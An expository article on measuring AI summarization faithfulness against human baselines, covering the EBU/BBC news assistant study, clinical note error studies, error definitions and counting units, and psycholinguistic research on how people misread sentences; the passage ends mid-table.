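# Setting human baselines for judging how faithfully AI summarizes and interprets text

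## What faithfulness means and why an error rate needs a human comparison

People use AI systems to summarize articles, meetings, medical notes and court papers, and to answer questions from documents they have not read. To test how well a system does this, an evaluator usually compares its text with the source and counts the places where the two disagree, which gives an error rate. Whether that rate is high or low depends on what it is compared with. An obvious choice is a human baseline, which is the error rate of people doing the same task.

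*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. Sourcing was at fault in 31% of answers and accuracy in 20%. These rates may well be bad, but nobody gave the same questions to a person and marked that person's answers by the same rules, so an editor cannot tell from them whether the assistants do worse than a junior reporter, a hurried reporter, or the editor's own website.

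### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the source it reports, whether or not the source is true. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about politics, checks faithfulness and truth separately. Its software first splits each answer into single claims and keeps only those that are faithful to the answer, in the sense of "preserving meaning without omission or addition". Fact-checkers then compare each remaining claim with outside evidence to see whether it is true.

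An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford. It seems to have reported its source correctly, but the source was a BBC article from 2006, so the information was out of date.

Chatbots often give wrong answers because they found a different source, not because they misread the right one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories to six chatbots in February 2026. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, and three language models sorted these by cause. In 490 cases, about a third, the chatbot had answered from a different source on the same topic. For example, one Hindi story gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but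 the chatbot's answer followed English-language maritime reports, which gave 10–12%. Chatbots misread the right source in only 49 cases and made related errors, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person or dropping a word like "proposed", in another 90. An evaluator who scored all 1,497 answers as unfaithful would be attributing them to misreading, when most came from failures of search.

### Three kinds of error

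Take this invented news item as the source:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane library on Saturdays from March. It expects to save £40,000 a year. The council will review the decision after six months.

Here are three summaries of it, each with one fault.

- *The council will close the Mill Lane library on Saturdays from March because few people visit then. It expects to save £40,000 a year and will review the decision after six months.* The reason is an **unsupported addition**, content that the source does not contain or imply. Many people call this a hallucination. It stays an unsupported addition even if the library really is empty on Saturdays.
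- *The council will close the Mill Lane library on Saturdays and expects to save £40,000 by March. It will review the decision after six months.* This is a **distortion**: every piece comes from the source, but the summary joins them so that they say something else. Clinical studies call it an inaccuracy.
- *The council will close the Mill Lane library on Saturdays from March. It expects to save £40,000 a year.* The review has gone. That is an **omission** if the reader needed to know about it.

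Omissions are hard to judge because every summary leaves things out. A resident deciding whether to object needs to know about the review, but an accountant adding up savings may not. The kinds of error also overlap. If the third summary also left out "on Saturdays", readers would think the library was closing altogether, so the omission would create a distortion.

The EBU and BBC collected real cases of all three. Perplexity's answer about a Birmingham refuse workers' strike contained two quotations that the journalists could not find in the cited sources or anywhere else. Gemini said that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the cited White House page described the tariffs as a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking. Copilot's answer about Chinese exports drew on a radio debate but gave only one of the two opposing views.

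One of their examples fits two kinds of error. A source reported that of 219 weather disasters in 2024, researchers had enough information to study 29 in detail, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed" events. The EBU and BBC list this under missing context, but the answer also misstates how many events were analyzed, which lowers the share intensified by climate change from 86% to 11%.

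### What the 45% counts

The 22 broadcasters in the study came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. The questions came from real audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written which. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialization, meaning value judgments added by the assistant that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. For each criterion, they marked the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

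Only part of the 45% concerns faithfulness. An answer with no link to any source was counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if it reported its unnamed source perfectly. Gemini alone produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues, and without it the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%. Counting minor issues as well raises the rate for all four assistants from 45% to 81%. The general accuracy rating compared answers with the facts on the day, so it mostly measures truth. The closest figure to a rate of unfaithfulness is that 15% of the answers that referred to the marking broadcaster's content as a source misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy, including errors in direct quotations. The EBU (2025) nevertheless headlined its press release with the claim that assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time, which is more than the count supports.

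The study included no answers written by people, and journalists took part only as markers. The one comparison over time was between the assistants and their own earlier versions. In the BBC's share of the data, the proportion of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round (362 answers) to 37% in the second (237 answers). In their conclusion, the EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organizations occasionally make errors of the type they counted, but they give no rate for newsroom errors to compare with the assistants' rate. They add that newsrooms have procedures for correcting such errors, and they leave open what level of performance would be "good enough".

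In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have appeared so far. When the EBU presented its case at a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe the free products of mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and today's assistants are very different systems.

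Newer evaluations have not filled the gap. Suzgun and colleagues did not test human readers on their questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, hand-marked several chatbots' answers to 22 questions for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its chatbot benchmark. It wants to hold machines to the standards "we expect from people in public life", but it marked the chatbots against its own benchmark answers and did not test people in public life for comparison.

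The phrase "human evaluation" can also mislead here. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators with graduate training compared pairs of summaries of 50 news items. They could see the source article but did not know which summary was which. The procedure was careful, but both summaries in each pair were system outputs, one of them corrected by the method under test, so the evaluation did not measure how well people summarize.

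### Four standards

An evaluator can hold an AI summary to at least four different standards, which answer different questions.

| Standard | Question it answers | Who would ask it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors at all | Does the text depart from its source anywhere? | A developer hunting for faults; a lawyer who needs exact wording |
| Ordinary human practice | Would errors rise or fall if AI took over work that people do now? | An employer or a newsroom manager |
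| Careful expert work | Is the AI good enough for work that calls for a specialist? | A hospital, a court, a regulator |
| What the reader would have understood from the source alone | Will the reader end up knowing more or less than after reading the original? | The reader; a public body that writes for a general audience |

The first standard needs no people other than the markers. A developer can use it to find faults and rank systems, and the BBC's comparison of its two rounds works without a human baseline. It does not help someone choose between the AI and a person, because it describes only the AI.

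Ordinary practice means the work people produce on a normal day, in the time they normally have. This work is often not as good as what they would produce if they knew a researcher would check every line.

"Careful expert work" can mean either the rules that experts endorse or the work that they produce. For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, and subject specialists then applied the resulting guidelines to AI answers. The specialists agreed well enough to suggest that the guidelines are usable. On what type of source an answer cited, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But the study tested only AI models, so it doesn't show how often experts' own writing would meet the guidelines. The EBU and BBC did much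 the same with the values of quality journalism. An expert rulebook that only the AI has to satisfy is nearly the same as the first standard.

The fourth standard differs in kind because it compares two readers. One could give the source to one group and the summary to another, then ask both the same questions. A summary with a small distortion might still leave people better informed than an article they skimmed or gave up on, but it might leave them worse informed if they would have remembered the article's qualifications. Readers are unlikely to find such distortions themselves, because the journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single answer could take multiple hours.

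Whether a chatbot does better or worse than people can depend on which people it is compared with. The best chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone who had just read the BBC article would probably do better, since the questions came from it, while someone with a search engine and two minutes might do much worse. Either could be a reasonable baseline, depending on the purpose. The format of the test would also matter, because the chatbots' accuracy fell by 16–17 points on average when they had to answer in their own words, and nobody knows how much people's would fall.

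### How a missing or badly chosen baseline misleads

When an evaluation has no human baseline, readers supply their own. Some probably assume that a competent person makes no errors, so they take 45% as proof that the assistants are useless. Others reason that everyone makes mistakes and dismiss the figure. The published data cannot settle the disagreement. Of the assistants' answers, 20% had significant accuracy issues. If reporters had answered the same questions to the same deadline and 5% of their answers had such issues, the assistants' rate would be four times the reporters'. If 30% did, the assistants would have done better than the reporters.

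A badly chosen baseline is harder to notice because it looks like evidence. If the assistants are compared with volunteers who get one minute per question, they will look better than they would against the staff they might replace. Comparing them with published articles that an editor and a lawyer have reviewed will make them look worse than comparing them with a reporter's first draft.

How checkers mark the answers matters as much as the choice of people. Few human texts get hours of checking per answer. A human error rate based on printed corrections would include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it would make people look too accurate compared with an AI system whose every sentence a journalist had closely checked. A borrowed baseline, which comes from an earlier study with different texts, rules or checkers, always carries some risk of this bias. A matched baseline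 costs more but reduces the risk, because people get the same sources and task as the AI and the same checkers mark both.

Even a fair count can mislead if it treats all errors alike. Perplexity's answer to one Czech question included the false claim that surrogacy is "prohibited by law", when Czech law neither bans nor permits it. In a simple count, a misspelled surname in the same answer would have added just as much to the total. Evaluators can avoid this by using severity weights, which give more penalty points to more serious errors.

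## Deciding what counts as an error and what it is counted against

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of places where an error could occur. The evaluator has to define both before anyone marks a summary, and these definitions can change the rate more than switching AI systems does.

### Which departures count

Suppose a summary of the Mill Lane story says the council will close the library on Saturdays "to save money". The source says the council expects to save £40,000 a year but doesn't give this as the reason. Most readers would accept the inference, but a strict checker would mark it as an unsupported addition.

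Published rules differ on what counts as an error. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge the faithfulness of summaries, instructs a language model checker to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and to mark doubtful sentences as unfaithful. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) accept broader or more specific wording and reasonable implications that the source supports. They also accept the loss of any amount of detail, so an evaluator who cares about omissions has to count them separately.

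In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rule for what counts as an error can matter. They studied three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation. A language model listed possible errors in the notes, then the same model and a second one each tried to refute them. For a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 possible errors, Fox and colleagues gave the same model two instructions. When they told it to reject an error if rejection was at all defensible, it upheld 9.3% of the possible errors, and 27.8% of the notes had at least one upheld error. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%, and 96.5% of the notes had at least one. They regard neither figure as the true rate. They also cite Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who found that the rate of flagged content in another set of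 notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences were counted as supported.

The rule on inferences is especially important for a human baseline, because experts infer a lot. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five GPs checked notes that doctors had written after mock consultations. One doctor wrote that a diabetic patient "Doesn't check blood sugars/urine at home", though the patient had not said so. Two of the five GPs marked the statement as incorrect, but the senior clinician who supervised the study found nothing wrong with the note, because doctors conventionally record home monitoring to show how severe the diabetes is. If checkers allow no inferences, they will mark doctors wrong for what other doctors consider normal practice, and an AI system told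 to stick to the transcript will look better by comparison.

### Passages with more than one reasonable reading

Sometimes the checkers agree on the rule but read the summary differently. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks about Europe's future "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but unfaithful if it means that Trump commented on both climate change and Brexit, because the article reports no comments by him on Brexit.

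Koupaee and colleagues propose labeling such summaries ambiguous instead of forcing a verdict. They define a summary as ambiguous if it has more than one correct reading given the source and those readings lead to opposite verdicts. They list 16 types of ambiguity in three main groups: reasoning left implicit, words or sentences with several meanings, and facts taken out of context. Professional linguists applied the list to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and 131 (17%) were labeled ambiguous.

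Deciding what is ambiguous was itself hard. The linguists' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was only about 0.40. It rose to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the linguists' answers, but this probably overstates how well two people would agree independently, because the experts were working from existing answers.

The same paper tests an automatic method in which four copies of a language model debate whether a summary is faithful. Two are assigned the position that it is and two the position that it is not, regardless of what they would have answered unprompted. They argue for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, further copies decide. On the meeting summaries, the debate reached a balanced accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 68.2% for a single model. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries,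 so guessing gives 50%.) To find ambiguous sentences, a model then read the arguments and looked for sound ones on both sides. This method reached 71.4%, compared with 59.3% for a model that had only the list of types. It is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide which sentences to leave out of a count.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the sentences that people had labeled ambiguous, every automatic checker they tried agreed more closely with the human verdicts. This is some evidence that ambiguity causes disagreement, though removing any set of hard cases would tend to raise agreement too.

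A bigger problem is that much of what Koupaee and colleagues call ambiguity is really disagreement about which departures from the source count as errors. In one of their examples, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in". The summary sentence has only one reading, and the question is whether to allow the inference. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, separate the two problems. They label a sentence "out-dependent" if it follows from the source only with outside knowledge, as when an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket and the summary says that he won the Masters six times. They reserve "ambiguous" for sentences whose possible readings get different labels. Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The two studies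 used different texts, but the definitions probably explain most of the gap between 17% and 1%.

An evaluator who uses a third label should report the error rate both without the doubtful sentences and with all of them counted as errors. For GPT-5, Ding and colleagues found 6% of sentences unfaithful and another 16% doubtful, so its error rate is between 6% and 22%. If an AI system does better than people at both ends of the range, the doubtful sentences do not change the result. Dropping them is risky because Koupaee and colleagues include vagueness among the types of doubtful sentence, so a writer, human or AI, could avoid errors by being vague.

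### The unit of count

Moramarco and colleagues found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements in doctors' notes and 3.9 in notes from the language models they tested, so the models made three times as many errors per note. But the models' notes were also longer, at 21.5 sentences against 16.9, so they made about 2.4 times as many errors per sentence. A hospital that wants to know how many errors will enter its records needs the per-note ratio, while a developer who wants to know how reliable each sentence is needs the per-sentence ratio.

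Omissions are harder to express as a rate because they don't appear in the summary. An evaluator can divide the number of omissions by the number of sentences in the source, the number of summaries, or the total number of errors. Fox and colleagues show how much this choice matters for clinical notes. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors that Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found, but only 23.1% of the errors in their own study. Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of notes with an accidental omission, which was 18%. By that measure, Fox and colleagues' figure is 15.4%. Rates of misquotation also depend on whether a study divides by the number of quotations or the number of articles.

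The evaluator also has to decide whether a repeated mistake counts once. A wrong name that appears in six sentences counts as six errors if the unit is the sentence and one if the unit is the summary. Fox and colleagues verified 618 errors in 565 notes, but several of their searches could find the same mistake, and they estimate that only about 265 were distinct.

### When one error fails the whole summary

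Under the common one-error rule, a summary is unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. The rule makes sense when the reader will rely on every line, though checkers who judge a summary as a whole do not always apply it. It also makes long summaries fail more often than short ones of the same quality.

The effect of length is easy to work out. Suppose that each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each sentence is free of errors with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* sentences are free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The share of summaries with at least one error is therefore

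1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1.47% of sentences contain an error and errors occur independently, at least one error will appear in about 7% of five-sentence summaries, 14% of ten-sentence summaries and 77% of hundred-sentence summaries. When the error rate per sentence is small, the share of summaries with an error is close to 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of errors per summary. This formula can be used when a study reports only errors per summary.

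The independence assumption often fails because errors cluster. One misheard fact can cause errors in several sentences, and some sources are harder to summarize than others. Fox and colleagues found an average of 1.09 errors per note. If errors were independent, about two-thirds of notes would contain at least one, but only 31.3% did. The median note had no errors and the worst had 18. Counting each mistake once gives 265 distinct errors, which lowers the average to 0.47 per note and the predicted share to 37%, much closer to the real one. (Another way of grouping the errors gave between 352 and 529 distinct ones, which would leave a larger gap.) Some of the remaining clustering comes from pooling three products, since the worst scribe had more than four times as many errors per note as the best.

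For a given number of errors, clustering makes the share of faulty summaries smaller than the formula gives. The share would be larger if errors were spread more evenly than by chance. Counting the faulty summaries directly is better where the data allow it.

### A worked example: 450 clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) published one of the largest hand-checked sets of AI clinical notes. Their 18 experiments, most of which compared ways of instructing GPT-4, used 25 consultations each and produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total. Two doctors checked each note against the consultation transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

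The checkers found 191 sentences with what Asgari and colleagues call hallucinations. Just over half were unsupported additions, such as invented facts or causes. The rest were distortions, in which the note negated something the patient had said or mixed up two topics. The column for additions here also counts both kinds together.

| | Additions | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
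| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues found nine times as many omissions as additions, but in their published percentages omissions look only a little more than twice as common. This is because omissions were counted against the sentences in the transcripts and additions against the sentences in the notes. The transcripts contained 49,590 sentences, almost four times as many as the notes. Asgari and colleagues correctly point out that an addition was more likely than an omission to be major, but there were still over three times as many major omissions as major additions.

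The average note had about 29 sentences, so the formula gives about 35% of notes with at least one addition if errors are independent. But the errors were not independent. Experiment 5, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 of the 191 additions. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate to about 31%, and any clustering within the other experiments would lower it further. Given the totals, at most 42% of notes could have had an addition, and only if no note had more than one.

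The 450 notes also differ in their source. Clinicians rather than AI wrote the notes in Experiment 17, and Experiment 18 used a different collection of consultations.

### Did the AI make fewer errors than doctors?

Asgari and colleagues say in their abstract that they "successfully reduced major errors below previously reported human note-taking rates". They took the human rate from Moramarco and colleagues and give it as at least 1 error and 4 omissions per note. The exact averages in Moramarco and colleagues' study were 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions.

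Those averages include errors of every severity, but the AI figures that Asgari and colleagues compare with them include only major errors and come only from Experiments 8 and 11, the best two of the 18. Readers can match the severities using the paper and its preprint, where Asgari and colleagues also report the minor additions in Experiment 8.

| Notes | Errors counted | Additions or incorrect statements per note | Omissions per note |
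| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors (Moramarco and colleagues) | All | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| AI, Experiment 8 | Major only | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| AI, Experiment 11 | Major only | 0.08 | 0 |
| AI, Experiment 8 | All | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| AI, Experiment 11 | All | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| All 450 notes | All | 0.42 | 3.8 |

With all severities included, the AI's additions are still well below the doctors' incorrect statements. Its omissions are not far below the doctors' in Experiment 8, and over all 450 notes the two are practically the same. The claim about major errors is untested, because Moramarco and colleagues' averages do not separate serious errors from trivial ones. Their GPs did tag some errors as critical, meaning they would lead to legal liability, and the annotations are public, so somebody could work out a human rate for these, though it would rest on a different definition of a serious error.

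Choosing the best two experiments also favors the AI. Asgari and colleagues refined their instructions by checking the results on what seem to be the same 25 consultations, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

Other differences between the studies would remain even if the severities matched:

- **Texts.** Both studies drew on the same collection of 57 mock consultations, which is unusually close for a borrowed baseline. But the doctors' figures cover only the part of the note that records the patient's history, while the AI notes also covered examination, diagnosis and plan. This gave the AI more chances to make errors.
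- **Definitions.** Moramarco and colleagues counted some mistakes twice. If a note said "No blood in stool" when the patient had mentioned streaks of blood on wiping, the GPs recorded one incorrect statement and one omission. They also counted omitted medical facts, whereas Asgari and colleagues counted omitted transcript sentences, and one sentence can contain several facts or none.
- **Checkers.** Moramarco and colleagues averaged the counts of five GPs who had listened to the audio. The GPs' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Nobody reviewed all their marks and removed the doubtful ones, as the senior clinician could do for the AI notes. That clinician, like all the authors, worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used some of the instructions under test.

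Most of the differences in definitions and checkers probably make the doctors look worse than they would have under Asgari and colleagues' procedure, though nobody has measured by how much. Two error counts are not necessarily comparable even when they come from the same consultations. Fox and colleagues ran their three scribes on all 57 consultations and found at least one error in 43.4% of the notes. This is higher than the 31–35% estimated above for GPT-4, but Fox and colleagues counted omissions as errors and used different rules, so it does not show that scribes have become worse.

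Asgari and colleagues had a better comparison in Experiment 17. Members of their clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and checkers marked these by the same procedure as the AI's notes, which makes them a small matched baseline. The clinicians' notes had slightly more additions than the AI's notes from Experiment 8, but fewer omissions.

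## How often readers misunderstand what they read

A person who summarizes a text can make mistakes while reading it or while writing about it. Psychologists have studied reading mistakes for more than forty years, mostly by asking university students what single sentences mean. These students read well, yet on some sentences more than half of their answers are wrong. As a human baseline, these rates would probably overstate how often people misread ordinary text, because the experimenters picked sentences that people were likely to misread.

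### Who did what to whom

In *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences*, Ferreira (2003) played sentences to native English speakers and asked them to name either the "do-er" or the "acted-on". The sentences were active ("The dog bit the man"), passive ("The man was bitten by the dog"), or in a less usual order ("It was the man that the dog bit"). Ferreira also swapped the nouns in some of them, so that the man bit the dog. Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019) report in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember* that Ferreira's listeners answered correctly for 93.5% of the active sentences and 81.5% of the passive ones. The listeners did worse on passives that described unlikely events, but likelihood made no difference for actives.

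Christianson, Luke and Ferreira (2010), in *Effects of Plausibility on Structural Priming*, repeated the test with 24 of the same sentences and analyzed the answers of 72 people. After hearing "The angler was caught by the fish", a listener saw the question "Catcher = fish?" and pressed a yes or no button. Listeners got 86% of active sentences right and 80% of passive ones. They got 88% of plausible sentences right and 79% of implausible ones.

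The listeners also heard 231 filler sentences, about four-fifths of them unremarkable, and got 12% of those wrong, the same error rate as for the plausible test sentences. Much of this error probably comes from the task, since the listeners had to get through some 250 unrelated sentences and decode questions in an odd format. The error rate was only about nine percentage points higher for sentences describing unlikely events.

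### First readings that linger

Most readers of the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" first assume that Anna dressed the baby. Then they reach "spit up", which needs a subject, and have to go back and reread "the baby" as that subject. Read correctly, the sentence means that Anna dressed herself. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to an interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out.

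In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001), Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues tested whether readers fully give up the wrong analysis. In five experiments, 128 students read sentences like this one and answered a yes-or-no question about each. In all but the first experiment, they read at their own pace and were told not to reread before moving on to the question. The table gives some results from those later experiments, averaged over all sentences of each form.

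| Example sentence | Question | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did Bill hunt the deer? | 29% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. | Did Bill hunt the deer? | 11% |
| As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor. | Did the steak fall to the floor? | 8% |
| As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor. | Did Harry chew the steak? | 51% |
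| The brown and juicy steak fell to the floor as Harry chewed. | Did Harry chew the steak? | 48% |
| While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up … | Did Anna dress the baby? | 57% |
| The same, with a comma after "dressed" | Did Anna dress the baby? | 12% |

Most readers correctly understood from the second half of the sentence that the steak fell, but many also kept their first reading, that Harry had chewed it. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they were probably not guessing.

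The steak sentences exaggerate the problem, though. Nearly half of the readers also said that Harry chewed the steak when the sentence began with the steak and contained no trap. If a man is chewing and a steak falls to the floor, readers can reasonably infer that he was chewing the steak, and a checker who allows reasonable inferences would not count that answer as an error. The Anna sentences are better evidence because "Anna dressed", with no object, can only mean that she dressed herself. In those sentences, the trap raised the rate of wrong answers from 12% to 57%.

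A comma was enough to remove the ambiguity, and most editors would have added one, but such sentences do get into print. Christianson and colleagues found one in Kate Atkinson's prize-winning novel *Behind the Scenes at the Museum*: "I moved from nothingness into being my mother was pretending to be asleep".

The error rate also depended greatly on the question. For the same sentence about Harry, readers answered wrongly 8% of the time when asked about the steak falling and 51% of the time when asked about the chewing. An experimenter who asked only the first question would have concluded that readers understood the sentence well.

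### False details that readers miss

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson (1981) described this Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning*. Their first experiment showed people questions on a screen for five seconds each. It included only four trick questions, and 52.3% of the answers to them missed the false detail. When other participants read statements in a booklet and judged whether they were true, the rate was 26.5%. In a third experiment, with questions in a booklet, it was 35.8%. The experimenters checked whether people knew the correct facts, so ignorance does not explain the misses.

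Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates two decades of similar experiments, in which the share of errors people missed varied widely with the wording and the instructions. In a French study, people missed 34.1% of false names in ordinary positions but only 9.2% when the sentence began with "It was" to draw attention to the name. In a Dutch study, they missed 32.9% when told to balance speed and accuracy and 18.3% when told to put accuracy first. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of a plane crash. About 60% noticed that survivors would not be buried, but only 23% did when the question referred to the "surviving dead".

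*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that people fell for misleading questions less often when the print was hard to read, but also gave fewer correct answers to questions that contained no error.

Strictly speaking, the Moses illusion is not unfaithful reading. If a source says that Moses built the ark, a faithful summary says so too, and one that silently changes the name to Noah distorts the source, even though Noah is correct. The illusion is more relevant to people who check summaries, because a checker who reads quickly could easily miss a wrong name if it belongs to someone similar to the right person.

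### Why readers settle for a partial meaning

One explanation for all these results is that people usually read just carefully enough for their purpose. On this "good-enough" account, readers do not always work out the full grammar of a sentence. They may stop once they have a meaning that makes sense, even if it does not match every word.

Ferreira proposed that readers use two shortcuts alongside a full grammatical analysis. One is to assume that the first noun did the action. The other is to pick the meaning that best fits what the reader knows about the world. For "The man was bitten by the dog", the first shortcut gives the wrong answer and the second gives the right one. For "The dog was bitten by the man", both are wrong, so only the grammatical analysis can correct them. It usually does, which is why most answers are right even for the hardest sentences.

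In 2001, Christianson and colleagues thought that readers misunderstood garden-path sentences because they didn't finish rebuilding the grammar. According to *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation*, later research suggests that readers do rebuild it but fail to suppress their first interpretation.

**Noisy-channel accounts** treat many apparent misreadings as sensible guesses about what the writer meant. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, set out the model, which comes from work by Gibson and colleagues (2013). A reader who sees a sentence *s*ₚ asks how probable it is that the writer intended a different sentence, *s*ᵢ, and made a slip:

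P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ₚ) ∝ P(*s*ᵢ) × P(*s*ᵢ → *s*ₚ)

The first term on the right is the probability that somebody would intend *s*ᵢ, and the second is the probability that *s*ᵢ would come out as *s*ₚ.

Gibson and colleagues used sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". This literally means that the candle received the daughter, but only about half of the answers reflected that meaning. The model predicts this. Suppose, for illustration, that writers intend the sensible meaning 100 times as often as the literal one, and drop the "to" from "gave the candle to the daughter" once in every 100 times. The two effects cancel out, so a reader should consider the two meanings equally likely. If a sentence requires a slip that writers make only once in 10,000 times, the literal meaning becomes 100 times more likely than the sensible one. This would explain why people in these experiments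 rarely misread implausible passives, which could be repaired only by swapping two nouns or by changing several words.

Bader and Meng tested the idea in German, where "the" changes its form to show who is doing what. Their readers often misinterpreted implausible sentences that put the object first, such as one that literally meant a bone had eaten a dachshund. Swapping the two words for "the" would have made such a sentence sensible and given it a more common word order. They seldom misinterpreted implausible passives. Misinterpretations of this kind were more common when the experiment contained fewer implausible sentences, as one would expect if readers estimate how likely a strange sentence is to be intentional.

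For an evaluator, a sensible correction can still be an error. If a source correctly reports that a man bit a dog, a reader who takes it to mean that the dog bit the man has misread it. But if the source contains a mistake, the reader of a summary may want it corrected. Evaluators therefore need to define in the scoring rules when a correction counts as faithful.

**The test questions may also cause some of the errors.** People may understand a sentence correctly but lose track of it while working out the answer. Paolazzi and colleagues ran four experiments in which people read sentences a piece at a time and then answered questions. They read passives faster than actives, which is hard to explain if passives are harder to understand. But they made more errors on passives in three of the four experiments. In the last experiment, working memory was related to this gap in accuracy but not to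 reading speed.

Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2021) avoided the problem with questions by testing readers with a second sentence instead. Sixty younger and 60 older adults read sentences such as "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", and then read that the peasant rode home afterwards. Anyone who thought the king had executed the peasant should have had trouble with the second sentence. The readers showed no sign of making that mistake during their first reading.

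There is also evidence that some misreading happens before people are asked about what they read. In *Event plausibility influences language comprehension in reversal anomalies*, Arkhipova, Vasishth and Rabovsky recorded the brain activity of 159 people as they read German sentences, some of which reversed the usual roles, as when a surfer attacks a shark. When people later answered a question about a reversed sentence correctly, their brains had shown a response that researchers associate with reanalyzing a sentence. When they answered wrongly, the recordings looked much as they did for ordinary sentences. The evidence that the response was absent was fairly weak (the data were about three times as likely if there was no response as if there was one), and people who weren't paying attention might produce the same pattern. But if everyone had understood the sentences and only forgotten them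 later, the recordings for right and wrong answers should not have differed before the question appeared.

Both explanations are probably right about some errors. The difference matters for a baseline because someone writing a summary can look back at the source, which should prevent errors of memory but does not prevent all errors. In *The source of misinterpretation effects*, Weiss, Bader and Meng left the sentence on the screen while 32 German speakers answered, and some still got it wrong. Unlikely meanings and unusual word order caused many more errors when people had to name who did what than when they only had to judge whether the sentence was plausible.

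### What adults can do with longer texts

Students reading single sentences are a poor guide to how the public reads a news article or a government letter. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills is a better guide because it gives people aged 16 to 65 texts of the kind they meet at work and in daily life, and they can consult the text while they answer. About 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies took part in the latest round, reported in *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024).

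| Literacy level | What readers at this level can typically do | Share of adults, OECD average |
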